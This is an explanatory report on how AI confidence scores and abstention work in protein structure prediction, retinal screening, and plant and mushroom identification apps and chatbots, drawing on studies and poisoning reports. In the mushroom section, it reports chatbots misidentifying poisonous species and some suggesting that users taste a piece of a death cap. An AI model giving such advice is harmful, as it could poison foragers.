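Biologists can use the pLDDT score to keep part of a prediction and discard the rest. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins, but only 58% of the residues had a score above 70. In DGAT2, an enzyme involved in making body fat, they looked for the pocket where a known drug-like molecule binds. The residues in the pocket they found had a median score of 93.7, so they modeled how the molecule fits there. Crystallographers usually trim off low-scoring regions before using predictions as starting points for interpreting X-ray data.

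How high a confidence score needs to be depends on the task. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å. A typical error of 1.1 Å hardly matters for that comparison, but it could ruin an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a pocket. AlphaFold shows the score and leaves the threshold to the user, so the same prediction can serve both purposes.

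Low pLDDT scores are also useful because they can identify disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no fixed shape. By one estimate, 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that a low pLDDT identified these residues with an AUROC of 0.897, about as well as the best program built for the purpose. AlphaFold's uncertainty about these regions comes largely from their lack of a fixed shape, which more training data wouldn't change.

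Biologists can quickly learn the basics of reading the score. In *Cracking AlphaFold2* (Boland and Ayres, 2024), 64 biochemistry undergraduates had two three-hour classes in which they predicted proteins from the mpox virus and used pLDDT and other measures to judge the results. The surveys covered the students' attitudes to biochemistry and computing, so they don't show whether the students became good at deciding which predictions to trust.

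### Confident regions that conflict with experiments

Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold against X-ray data for 102 protein structures. They compared its predictions with maps of electron density in the crystals that they had calculated without using the published structures. They also measured how far the predicted position of each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published structure.

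| pLDDT | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score ranks residues well, but one in ten of those in the top confidence band was off by more than 2 Å, which is longer than most chemical bonds. Some disagreement is normal because proteins are flexible, but when experimenters crystallised the same protein in two different ways, only 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å, and the median difference was 0.3 Å.

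About 86% of the residues in the sample had scores above 90. The figures in the table therefore imply that roughly two-thirds of all errors over 2 Å were in dark blue regions. A biologist who checked only the yellow and orange parts of these predictions would have missed most of the large errors.

Many of these errors don't contradict the calibration test, because the pLDDT measures only local accuracy. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold predicts each half perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. Nearly all the short distances are right, so almost every residue should get a high score. But if a biologist aligns one half of the prediction with the real structure, the other half will be in the wrong place. Terwilliger and colleagues found this kind of distortion in many predictions. When they corrected for it, the median difference between predicted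 and published structures fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. AlphaFold has a separate output, the predicted aligned error, for judging the relative positions of a protein's parts, but the colours don't show it.

Side chains are another weak point, since the pLDDT is based on the central carbon atoms. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of side chains were in a clearly different position from the published structure, and at least 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Of the 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name, which are the ones biologists care about most, 53 (also 7%) were incompatible with the data.

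AlphaFold also ignores much of a protein's surroundings. The version that Terwilliger and colleagues tested does not account for bound molecules, metal ions, chemical modifications or conditions such as acidity. If a pocket changes shape when a drug enters it, a score of 95 for the empty pocket is not evidence about its shape with the drug inside. Partner proteins matter too, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found much lower accuracy in chains whose contacts are mostly with other proteins. In one example, the prediction was largely wrong for the part of a chain that gripped its partners, but that part had a low score, so users could have known not to trust it.

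### Good predictions with low scores

A cut-off at 70 also discards some good predictions. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, examined low-scoring regions across all human proteins and found three main types. "Barbed wire" consists of wide loops that look nothing like a real protein. "Pseudostructure" looks like badly formed pieces of protein. "Near-predictive" regions are packed together like an ordinary folded protein, and some are almost correct. AlphaFold gave low or very low scores to its predictions for two parts of a human protein complex that helps start protein production, but those predictions closely matched the experimental structure.

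Nobody knows how common such cases are. Williams and colleagues had trouble finding experimental structures for comparison, because the proteins that are easy to study in the laboratory are mostly the ones AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. The calibration test had to leave out the same hard-to-study proteins, which is a reason for caution about its results too. Williams and colleagues found some signs that the newer AlphaFold 3 gives such regions higher scores, but they did not have a full set of its predictions for human proteins.

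No single pLDDT cut-off separates the three types. Removing everything below 50 gets rid of most barbed wire, but pseudostructure occurs throughout the range from 20 to 70. Williams and colleagues built a tool that combines pLDDT with checks on how tightly the residues pack and whether their geometry is physically reasonable. A biologist can use it to keep the well-packed regions that a simple cut-off would remove.

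In July 2026, Sarti and Cazals looked for the opposite error, high scores on implausible structures. They counted each residue's neighbours within 10 Å and compared the pattern with examples of plausible and implausible structure. In 15.8% of 23,393 AlphaFold predictions for human proteins, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by this measure, and in 2.1%, at least half did. Most of these residues were in long, bent helices, which AlphaFold tends to produce where a protein is disordered. Standard geometry checks missed them because each short piece of such a helix looks normal.

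The 15.8% is a rate of disagreement between two scores, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. Sarti and Cazals say their labels aren't reliable enough to calculate the new score's accuracy. Some of the implausible examples also came from AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, the same set that Sarti and Cazals then evaluated. Better evidence comes from 273 proteins with no experimental structure but with regions that experiments had shown to be disordered. In some groups of these proteins, AlphaFold gave a definite structure to up to 80% of the disordered residues.

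Confidence scores give mixed results on unfamiliar sequences. Williams and colleagues mention that nonsense sequences seem to produce mostly pseudostructure, so their scores are appropriately low. But Sarti and Cazals cite a 2024 experiment in which changing only five residues could produce a drastically different structure, often with about the same confidence.

### A screening system that refuses some photographs

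A biologist who doubts a prediction can often wait for an experiment, but a nurse with a patient in the room has to decide what to do next. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

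Under the existing system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses felt they could recognise the disease but not judge its severity. One nurse said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses typically emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and got the results a week or two later. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

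The system checks the quality of each photograph before grading it, and rejects the photograph as "ungradable" if the quality falls below a threshold. This is a form of abstention based on image quality, not on the system's confidence in a particular diagnosis. The developers had good reason to include the check, because they had trained the model on high-quality scans and a blurred or dark area could hide signs of disease. A false all-clear could lead to a patient losing their sight.

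### What the refusals cost

Google's researchers regularly visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photos. Many photos were of lower quality than the scans used in training because nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the system's quality threshold and the quality of photos that clinics with few resources could produce.

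When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. They were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease and thought the trip unnecessary. Other delays came from sending photographs over the internet for processing, not from abstention. At one clinic with a slow connection, the staff screened only ten patients in two hours.

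The system also had clear benefits when it worked. Some nurses hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, said one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with the tool.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the system automatically referring every such patient. The threshold could stay the same, because a specialist now reviewed each refused photograph before the patient had to travel. Beede says the change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

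### Do rejected patients need a specialist?

The case for automatic referral depends on how many of these patients had the disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 3,567 people in Scotland's screening programme had ungradable photographs at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% were still ungradable. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed 799 patients in a programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. Their rates of the forms that threaten sight add up to at most 6%, which wasn't substantially higher than among other patients.

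If the same rate applied in Thailand, a clinic that referred 20 patients because their photographs were ungradable would find about one case of sight-threatening disease. Saving one person's sight may well justify 19 wasted trips, so ignoring the refusals would be a poor solution. But a specialist who can rule out disease from the photograph and the patient's records could avoid many of those trips at much lower cost. Referral can also reveal other problems. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a figure of 50% for the share of patients with ungradable pictures who have some significant eye disease, including conditions other than retinopathy.

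People also disagree about which photographs are ungradable. In the same paper, human readers rejected between 3% and 27% of photographs. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a study in Kenya, one grader rejected 105 images, and another considered 46 of them good enough to grade. A nurse who disagrees with the system about whether a picture can be graded may therefore be right, but may still misread the picture.

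Better photographs reduce the problem. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested a hand-held camera on 700 people with diabetes. Without eye drops to widen the pupils, 31.0% had at least one eye that a grader couldn't assess, compared with 11.4% after drops. Cameras also vary, ranging from 2 to 18 megapixels in the Thai national programme, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*.

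### Accuracy in nine clinics

Alongside the fieldwork, Google and its Thai partners measured the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got the system's recommendation on the spot, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A panel of specialists provided the reference diagnoses.

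| Sight-threatening retinopathy | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Share of cases found | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Share of healthy patients cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found significantly more cases than the regional specialists without raising more false alarms. However, its accuracy needs to be read together with its rejection rate, because a system that can reject difficult photographs has an advantage if the comparison leaves them out, as studies of retinal screening often do. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician puts the share of images rejected in this study at between 8% and 39%. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

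The review also describes how England has tested such software. There, any photograph that the software flags goes to a human grader. In a comparison of eight products on about 200,000 screening visits, the share flagged ranged from 23% to 74%. The burden a cautious system places on people depends heavily on who handles the cases it passes on. In England, flagging three-quarters of photographs would save the graders little work, but it wouldn't send three-quarters of patients to another clinic.

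### Grading an answer or refusing to give one

AlphaFold gives separate confidence scores for different parts of a protein, so a biologist can keep the parts predicted with high confidence. The retinal system rejects the whole photograph, even if the visible part shows clear disease. A graded answer would preserve that information, and clinics could set different thresholds depending on how far they are from a specialist.

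But a graded answer leaves more of the interpretation to the user. Biologists have time to look at a structure from several angles, compare it with other evidence and plan an experiment. A nurse who sees dozens of patients an hour has much less time, and most of the nurses couldn't judge the severity of the disease themselves. They might mistake "no disease, 60% confidence" for an all-clear, whereas a refusal is hard to misread. A sensible compromise for screening might be for the system to report clear signs of disease even in a poor photograph, but never to give an all-clear based on one. Some patients would still have to wait for a specialist's review.

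None of these studies compared the two designs, or compared either one with a version that had no uncertainty estimate. The tests of AlphaFold establish that its score tracks accuracy, but they can't show how much the score improves biologists' decisions, since a biologist might distrust a tangle of loose loops even without the orange coloring that marks low confidence. AlphaFold's wide use isn't evidence of this either, because the predictions would be valuable even without scores.

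The Thai fieldwork is good evidence that refusals caused hardship, because the researchers saw it happen. But there were no similar clinics where the system graded every photograph, so nobody can say how many missed cases the refusals prevented. Every patient in the accuracy study got the system, so the study can't show whether the system led more people to receive treatment or keep their sight. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call the supposed advantages of deployment "implied but unproven", including better attendance at follow-up appointments and more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They add that finding more disease helps only if the health system can treat it.

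The review in Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in which all the young people with diabetes who were offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider in the usual way. This is strong evidence for screening people during a clinic visit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of letting the system refuse poor photographs. Measuring that effect would require a trial in which some clinics use a system that refuses poor photographs and others use the same system with a graded answer instead.

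## Confidence in plant and mushroom identification apps

A plant or mushroom app receives phone photos of whatever people choose, whereas Google's retinal system receives one kind of photograph, taken by a nurse with a special camera. The app compares each photo with the species it has learned and returns one or more names. Most users ask because they don't know the species, so they can't easily tell when a name is wrong.

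These apps routinely encounter unfamiliar inputs, partly because many species are missing from their training data. Flora Incognita, an app that began with the plants of central Europe, covered about 16,000 species and other groups by 2023. iNaturalist, a platform where people share sightings of all kinds of living things, covered 90,290 by 2024. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 119 plant species in Alberta, Canada. Flora Incognita did not cover seven of them, although all seven are common there. The gaps are probably larger for fungi. Gizmodo cites a report that counts more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom in North America, most of them poorly understood.

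A photograph of a familiar species may also leave out the features needed to identify it. In *The Best Fungi Identification Apps*, the naturalist James Common (2026) lists features that may be needed to identify a fungus, such as how the gills attach, the colour of the spores and how the flesh bruises. An ordinary photograph may show none of them. In the Alberta test, the hardest plants to identify were grasses and their relatives. Flora Incognita's first suggestion was right for 53% of these photographs, compared with 87% for other herbs. For iNaturalist, the figures were 32% and 79%. Flowers or seeds in the picture raised accuracy on the grasses by 33 percentage points for Flora Incognita and 50 for iNaturalist. But the test took place in a drought, and 74% of the grass photographs showed only leaves and stems.

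### No name, several names or a broader name

Flora Incognita gives its best suggestion a score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.2, the app gives no name. Between 0.2 and 0.7 it gives more than one. The app also asks for pictures of different parts of the plant and combines their scores. Wanigasinghe and colleagues used a simple version of this method, which takes the average over the set P of photographs:

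$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} s_p$$

Suppose the app gives the wrong species 0.9 and the right one 0.05 from a photo of the leaf, 0.1 and 0.8 from the flower, and 0.2 and 0.6 from the whole plant. The averages are 0.40 for the wrong species and 0.48 for the right one. The right species ranks first despite the confident mistake on the leaf, and under the app's thresholds the user would see more than one name. In Alberta, averaging raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.9% for Flora Incognita and from 66.5% to 72.5% for iNaturalist, although it generally lowered the scores.

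The lower threshold removed few mistakes. Only 209 of the 5,291 photographs scored below 0.2, and about a fifth of the first suggestions for the rest were still wrong. Wrong suggestions tended to have lower scores than right ones, so a higher threshold would have removed more of them, but also more correct names. The list of several names is a less drastic alternative, but it resembles a prediction set without the guarantee, and the user has to choose from it. Wanigasinghe and colleagues counted only the first name because they assumed that even field technicians would be ill-equipped to choose one further down the list.

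iNaturalist takes a different approach and recommends a broader group when it is unsure of the species. If three species in one genus have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, none of them is likelier than not, but the genus has a probability of 0.9.

Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's co-director, gave accuracy figures for the early version in a 2017 discussion, *Identification Tool Suggestions*. In a test on 50,000 photographs, the first species listed was correct 57% of the time. The app could recommend a broader group for 77% of the photographs, and 93% of those recommendations were correct. Out of every 100 photographs, about 72 therefore got a correct recommendation, 5 got a wrong one and 23 got none. A user who always accepted the first species would have been wrong about 43 of them.

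Accuracy rises because a broader group is easier to identify, but the answer may be less useful. "Insect" is correct for a photograph of a beetle but tells most people nothing new. Loarie's figures don't show how broad the groups were, and they come from a 2017 model. In the Alberta test, which used iNaturalist's 2024 model, the genus of the first suggestion was right 73.7% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93%, because the fallback can choose a group broader than a genus or recommend none.

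### A score that iNaturalist hid and then displayed

For some years iNaturalist didn't show the scores, from 0 to 1, that it used to rank its suggestions. In a 2019 forum thread, *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a member of its team explained that the scores weren't really a measure of confidence. The team member said users would find it "way too tempting" to read them as one and to rely on a black box over their own judgement.

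The system ordered its suggestions using nearby sightings as well as the picture. If the leading candidates all belonged to the dog family, and people nearby had recorded far more coyotes than red foxes, it moved coyote up. This makes sense for most sightings, but it ranks locally rare species lower, even though a rare species may be the one that matters.

iNaturalist later displayed the scores after all, first as a row of five dots and then as a percentage. In 2026 users were still asking for the percentage on its website and in its Android app. The staff's worry was reasonable, and a percentage sign makes the misreading more likely. But hiding the number leaves the user with a bare name, which can look more certain than a name with 40% beside it. A better course would be to calibrate the scores before displaying them.

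### What a Pl@ntNet score was worth

Pernat, Memedemin and colleagues (2024) tested the calibration of Pl@ntNet, a French plant app, in *Extracting secondary data from citizen science images reveals host flower preferences*. They wanted to know which flowers a Mexican wasp visits, so they ran 1,739 photographs of the wasp through the app. Two botanists identified the plants without seeing the app's answers. The botanists could name the species in 630 photographs, the genus in 1,049 and the family in 1,204. The table splits the study's cumulative counts into separate bands and shows how often Pl@ntNet's first suggestion matched the botanists' identification.

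| Pl@ntNet's score | Same species | Same genus | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 75% (21 of 28) | 97% (29 of 30) | 94% (32 of 34) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 68% (51 of 75) | 88% (92 of 104) | 92% (103 of 112) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 34% (49 of 146) | 81% (167 of 205) | 89% (200 of 225) |
| Below 0.3 | 23% (88 of 381) | 55% (393 of 710) | 74% (613 of 833) |

Someone who read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of the right species would have been too trusting here. It is unclear by how much, because with only 28 photographs the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 87%. In the two middle bands, agreement on the species roughly matched the scores. The score also separated good answers from bad ones.

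The table also supports falling back to a broader identification. At scores between 0.3 and 0.5, the species was right one time in three and the genus four times in five. An app that showed only the species with "40%" beside it would omit the more reliable genus identification.

Plants were hard to identify in these pictures because the photographers had aimed at the wasp. Pl@ntNet gave only 36 of the 1,739 pictures a score above 0.8, and the botanists couldn't name the species in eight of those. They saw no plant at all in 194 pictures. Pl@ntNet typically responded to such pictures with a long list of low-scoring species, which is a reasonable warning, though "no plant found" would be clearer. The app does much better on more ordinary photographs. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* describes a test of six apps on 38 species in which Pl@ntNet was one of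 the two most accurate but was still wrong about one time in eight.

### Tests on mushrooms

The worst result of a wrong plant name is usually an incorrect database record. The reliance threshold is far higher for someone who plans to eat the plant or mushroom. If a good meal is worth 1 point and a fatal poisoning loses 10,000, the forager needs to be more than 99.99% sure it is safe to eat.

No mushroom app comes close to that. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), three researchers in Australia independently tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens. The specimens came from enquiries to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, and an expert had identified each one.

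| | Picture Mushroom | Mushroom Identificator | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specimens identified correctly | 49% | 35% | 35% |
| Poisonous mushrooms identified correctly | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Death caps identified correctly | 60% | 67% | 27% |

The ranking means little because the confidence intervals are so wide (0 to 100% for Picture Mushroom's overall result). Overall accuracy is also a poor guide for foragers, as the last row shows. Mushroom Identificator tied for last place overall but recognised the largest share of death caps, which cause many of the world's fatal mushroom poisonings.

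A larger test, published in *npj Science of Food* in 2026, used more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species to evaluate 12 tools, according to the news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, when the light was poor, or when the mushroom was still a young button. The report adds that the apps compute a ranked list of probabilities but display only one name.

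Marketing makes this worse. The store page of *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* advertises that users can "instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI". Another app, *Mushroom Identifier*, advertises an accuracy of 95.07%, but its description also offers results from "a photo of an insect", so the figure may not refer to mushrooms. Even if it does, it is an average over more than 5,000 species.

### Chatbots with and without room for doubt

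Many people now show their photograph to a chatbot instead of an identification app. The company Quesma ran two tests of this in 2026. In the first, it gave each model 1,040 photographs of 55 European species and asked for five Latin names and nothing else, so the models could not add caveats. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the most. In the second, it showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, asked an ordinary question and let them answer freely.

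Most models were no better at naming the mushroom when they were free to express doubt. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, perhaps because it more often declined to commit to a species. The text around the name did change, however. Across all the free answers, Quesma found five dangerous errors, and four of them carried some caveat. In the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash called a poisonous brown roll-rim a shiitake and gave no warning.

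That is better than a bare list of names, but nearly every answer came with a warning, so the warnings did little to show which answers were wrong. Quesma also counted how often models asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside. The last column gives the AUROC for using that request as a warning sign, calculated from the two percentages.

| | Asked when right | Asked when wrong | AUROC |
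|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 100% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 100% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 81% | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 96% | 0.83 |

Quesma calls GPT-6 Astra "wiser" than Gemini for requesting more information so often. Every picture showed a poisonous mushroom, so the requests were justified. The value of such routine requests depends on the information requested. A photograph of the stem's base, for example, might settle the identification. Claude Sonnet 5 made the most informative requests of the four models, although it named the fewest species correctly.

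An answer can also contain both a warning and bad advice. Quesma published the models' answers to one photograph of a death cap, taken from above. Most of the models misidentified it as a brittlegill, a group that includes edible species, and told the user not to eat it. At least two of them also suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out to narrow down the species. Quesma picked its published examples by hand, so they don't show how common such advice is.

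### Poisonings

In August 2026, the health service of the *People's Daily* reported that a family of three from Wuhan had been poisoned by mushrooms they checked with an AI tool (*一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU*, 2026). The parent, who claimed years of experience picking mushrooms, had photographed them for the tool as an extra check. The tool did not warn that they were poisonous, and all three fell ill after eating them. A child's liver enzymes rose to more than 100 times the normal level, and she spent days in intensive care before she was out of danger.

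A report from the broadcaster CCTV, *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), seems to describe the same family, though it places them in Guizhou. In its version, the tool answered "non-toxic". The difference matters for the design of warnings because, if the tool just didn't mention poison, the family took that to mean the mushrooms were safe. Neither report names the tool or gives its full answer, so we can't tell from them whether a confidence score would have shown any doubt.

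The toxins in death caps usually cause no symptoms for eight to ten hours, according to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026). Vomiting and diarrhoea follow and then ease, while the liver damage continues. A person who trusts an app's wrong identification may therefore seem to be recovering just when treatment is most urgent.

Mushroom poisonings in France became news in the autumn of 2026. *Mushroom picking* (Service Public, 2026) reports nearly 500 in September, and *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports 700 by 21 October. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) reports 211 in October in Nouvelle-Aquitaine alone, under a headline that attributes the poisonings to AI. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports only that specialists suspect AI. The totals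 can't show whether AI is responsible, because poisonings could also rise when a good year for mushrooms brings out more pickers.

French poison centres received reports of 1,923 poisonings between July and December 2022. Apps played a part in 30 of them (1.6%), including two fatal cases (Connexion France, 2023). The true share may have been higher, since patients don't always mention an app, and it has probably grown now that so many people use chatbots. Anses, the French food safety agency, advises people not to eat any mushroom they identified with an app.

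### What a better display could prevent

The most preventable harm comes from apps that hide their own doubt. CCTV's experts explain that an app first decides which species a photograph resembles and then looks up whether that species is poisonous. Suppose it gives 80% to an edible field mushroom and 20% to the death cap. For another picture it gives 80% to the field mushroom and 20% to a second edible species. Both users see "field mushroom, edible", perhaps with 80% beside it, but one of them faces a 20% chance of a deadly meal. A more useful display would add up the probabilities of all the poisonous species T on the app's list:

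$$P(\text{poisonous}) = \sum_{k \in T} p_k$$

Showing this figure, or just naming the most dangerous lookalike, requires no new model. Doing so could plausibly stop some people from eating a mushroom the app had identified with low confidence.

Adding up the scores for poisonous species would not prevent confident mistakes. A poisonous species missing from the app's list adds nothing to the sum, and the mould identifier's high scores became unreliable when the pictures came from other hospitals. No score can recover what the photograph leaves out. CCTV's experts compare a lethal white amanita with an edible white termite mushroom. The amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its base, while the termite mushroom has a long root instead. If the picker cuts the stem and photographs the cap, the cup or root stays in the ground and out of the picture. The app should then ask for another picture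 or refuse to identify the mushroom.

A score of this kind could never be credible evidence that a mushroom is safe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 "safe" verdicts are wrong, a developer would need about 30,000 correct ones in a row, on photographs like those that users take. The tests described here ranged in size from 78 specimens to about a thousand photographs. Much weaker evidence is enough for a display to give a forager good reason to throw a mushroom away.

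Confidence displays cannot prevent some other poisonings. Some French cases come from edible mushrooms that people stored badly or undercooked. Dimitrova and colleagues mention poisonous mushrooms that get mixed in with edible ones, and correctly identifying one mushroom doesn't show that the rest of the basket is safe. The Wuhan parent's confidence came partly from experience, and a displayed percentage might not have reduced it.

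More warnings could also lead more anxious users to call poison centres, tying up phone lines needed by people who have eaten a death cap. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that since the summer, thousands of people made anxious by a quick AI search, some of them about mouldy food, have been overloading the phone lines of French poison centres and exhausting their staff.

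## What surveys, interviews and audits show

A figure of 80% beside a mushroom's name helps users only if they know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues asked people what they think a chatbot's confidence means and tested how much it changes their opinion of an answer. They ran three studies in the United States: interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151.

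### What people take confidence to mean

The eight interviewees were between 16 and 29 years old and used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects, with a label or percentage under each answer. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, which is the meaning used in calibration. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One, who thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

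These interpretations have different consequences. Suppose a chatbot gives ten instructions for taking a medicine, with "85%" underneath. If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, most such answers contain no mistakes, but if it is the share of instructions that are accurate, a typical answer contains one or two. Someone who thinks the system has already checked the instructions has no reason to look for mistakes.

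Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague without an explanation of where it came from. They could accept a right answer with low confidence but considered a wrong answer with high confidence serious, and one person said it would probably make them stop using AI. They also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted. The interviews covered only eight young people, so they don't show how common these views are.

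The survey, from May 2025, covered adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health or medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when the chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Perhaps they don't know that a chatbot will give a percentage if asked, or don't believe the percentage.

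### An experiment with 5,151 people

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, a school physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about labetalol gave the maximum dose as 7,400 mg a day, about three times the correct maximum.

One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw sources, a confidence label, a label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again. The table covers the roughly 4,100 people who saw a sign of high or low confidence.

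| | Rated accuracy, before learning the truth | Change in trust, after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 | −0.41 |
| Answer was right | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Answer was wrong | 3.62 | −1.42 |

People rated answers 0.15 points more accurate when the displayed confidence was high rather than low, about the same increase as when the answer was right rather than wrong. A difference of that size corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The displayed confidence couldn't help them, because the researchers had paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike.

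The type of indicator also made a small difference to trust at first. Trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge systems by their accuracy. But confidence scores are meant for people who don't yet know whether the answer is right, so the lack of a later effect is no reason to leave them out.

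The small effect beforehand is more discouraging, though the experiment may understate it. Participants looked at a static picture and made no decisions. People responded strongly to confidence scores in the betting game described earlier, where money depended on each judgement. The comparison between types of indicator also combined high and low confidence, whose effects could partly cancel out.

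Trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence. The researchers suggest that people judge confident mistakes more harshly, but those participants generally started with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust would have fallen further even if everyone had ended up at the same level. They also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well on medical questions. People rated medical answers as less accurate overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on those ratings did not differ significantly between topics.

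### Nurses reading a forecast

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with four nurses and 12 hospital ward managers or their assistants. For the next 30 days, it forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded 95% band, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time, and a note explaining how to read it. A third also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

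In the table, confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7. The other rows show F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of correct days that people chose. A perfect score is 1.

| | Line only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
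| Finding the most certain forecasts of demand | | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the least certain forecasts of absences | | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Adding the band lowered people's confidence by about one point, a statistically significant drop. The third version did not differ significantly from either of the others, and everyone used it last, so practice may have affected its score. People who read the forecasts more accurately were not significantly more confident, but with only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

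Many participants misread the band. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest. Suppose Monday's forecast is eight nurses, with a band from seven to nine, and Tuesday's is five, with a band from two to eight. Monday's band reaches higher, but Tuesday's forecast is much less certain. The explanatory note did not prevent this mistake.

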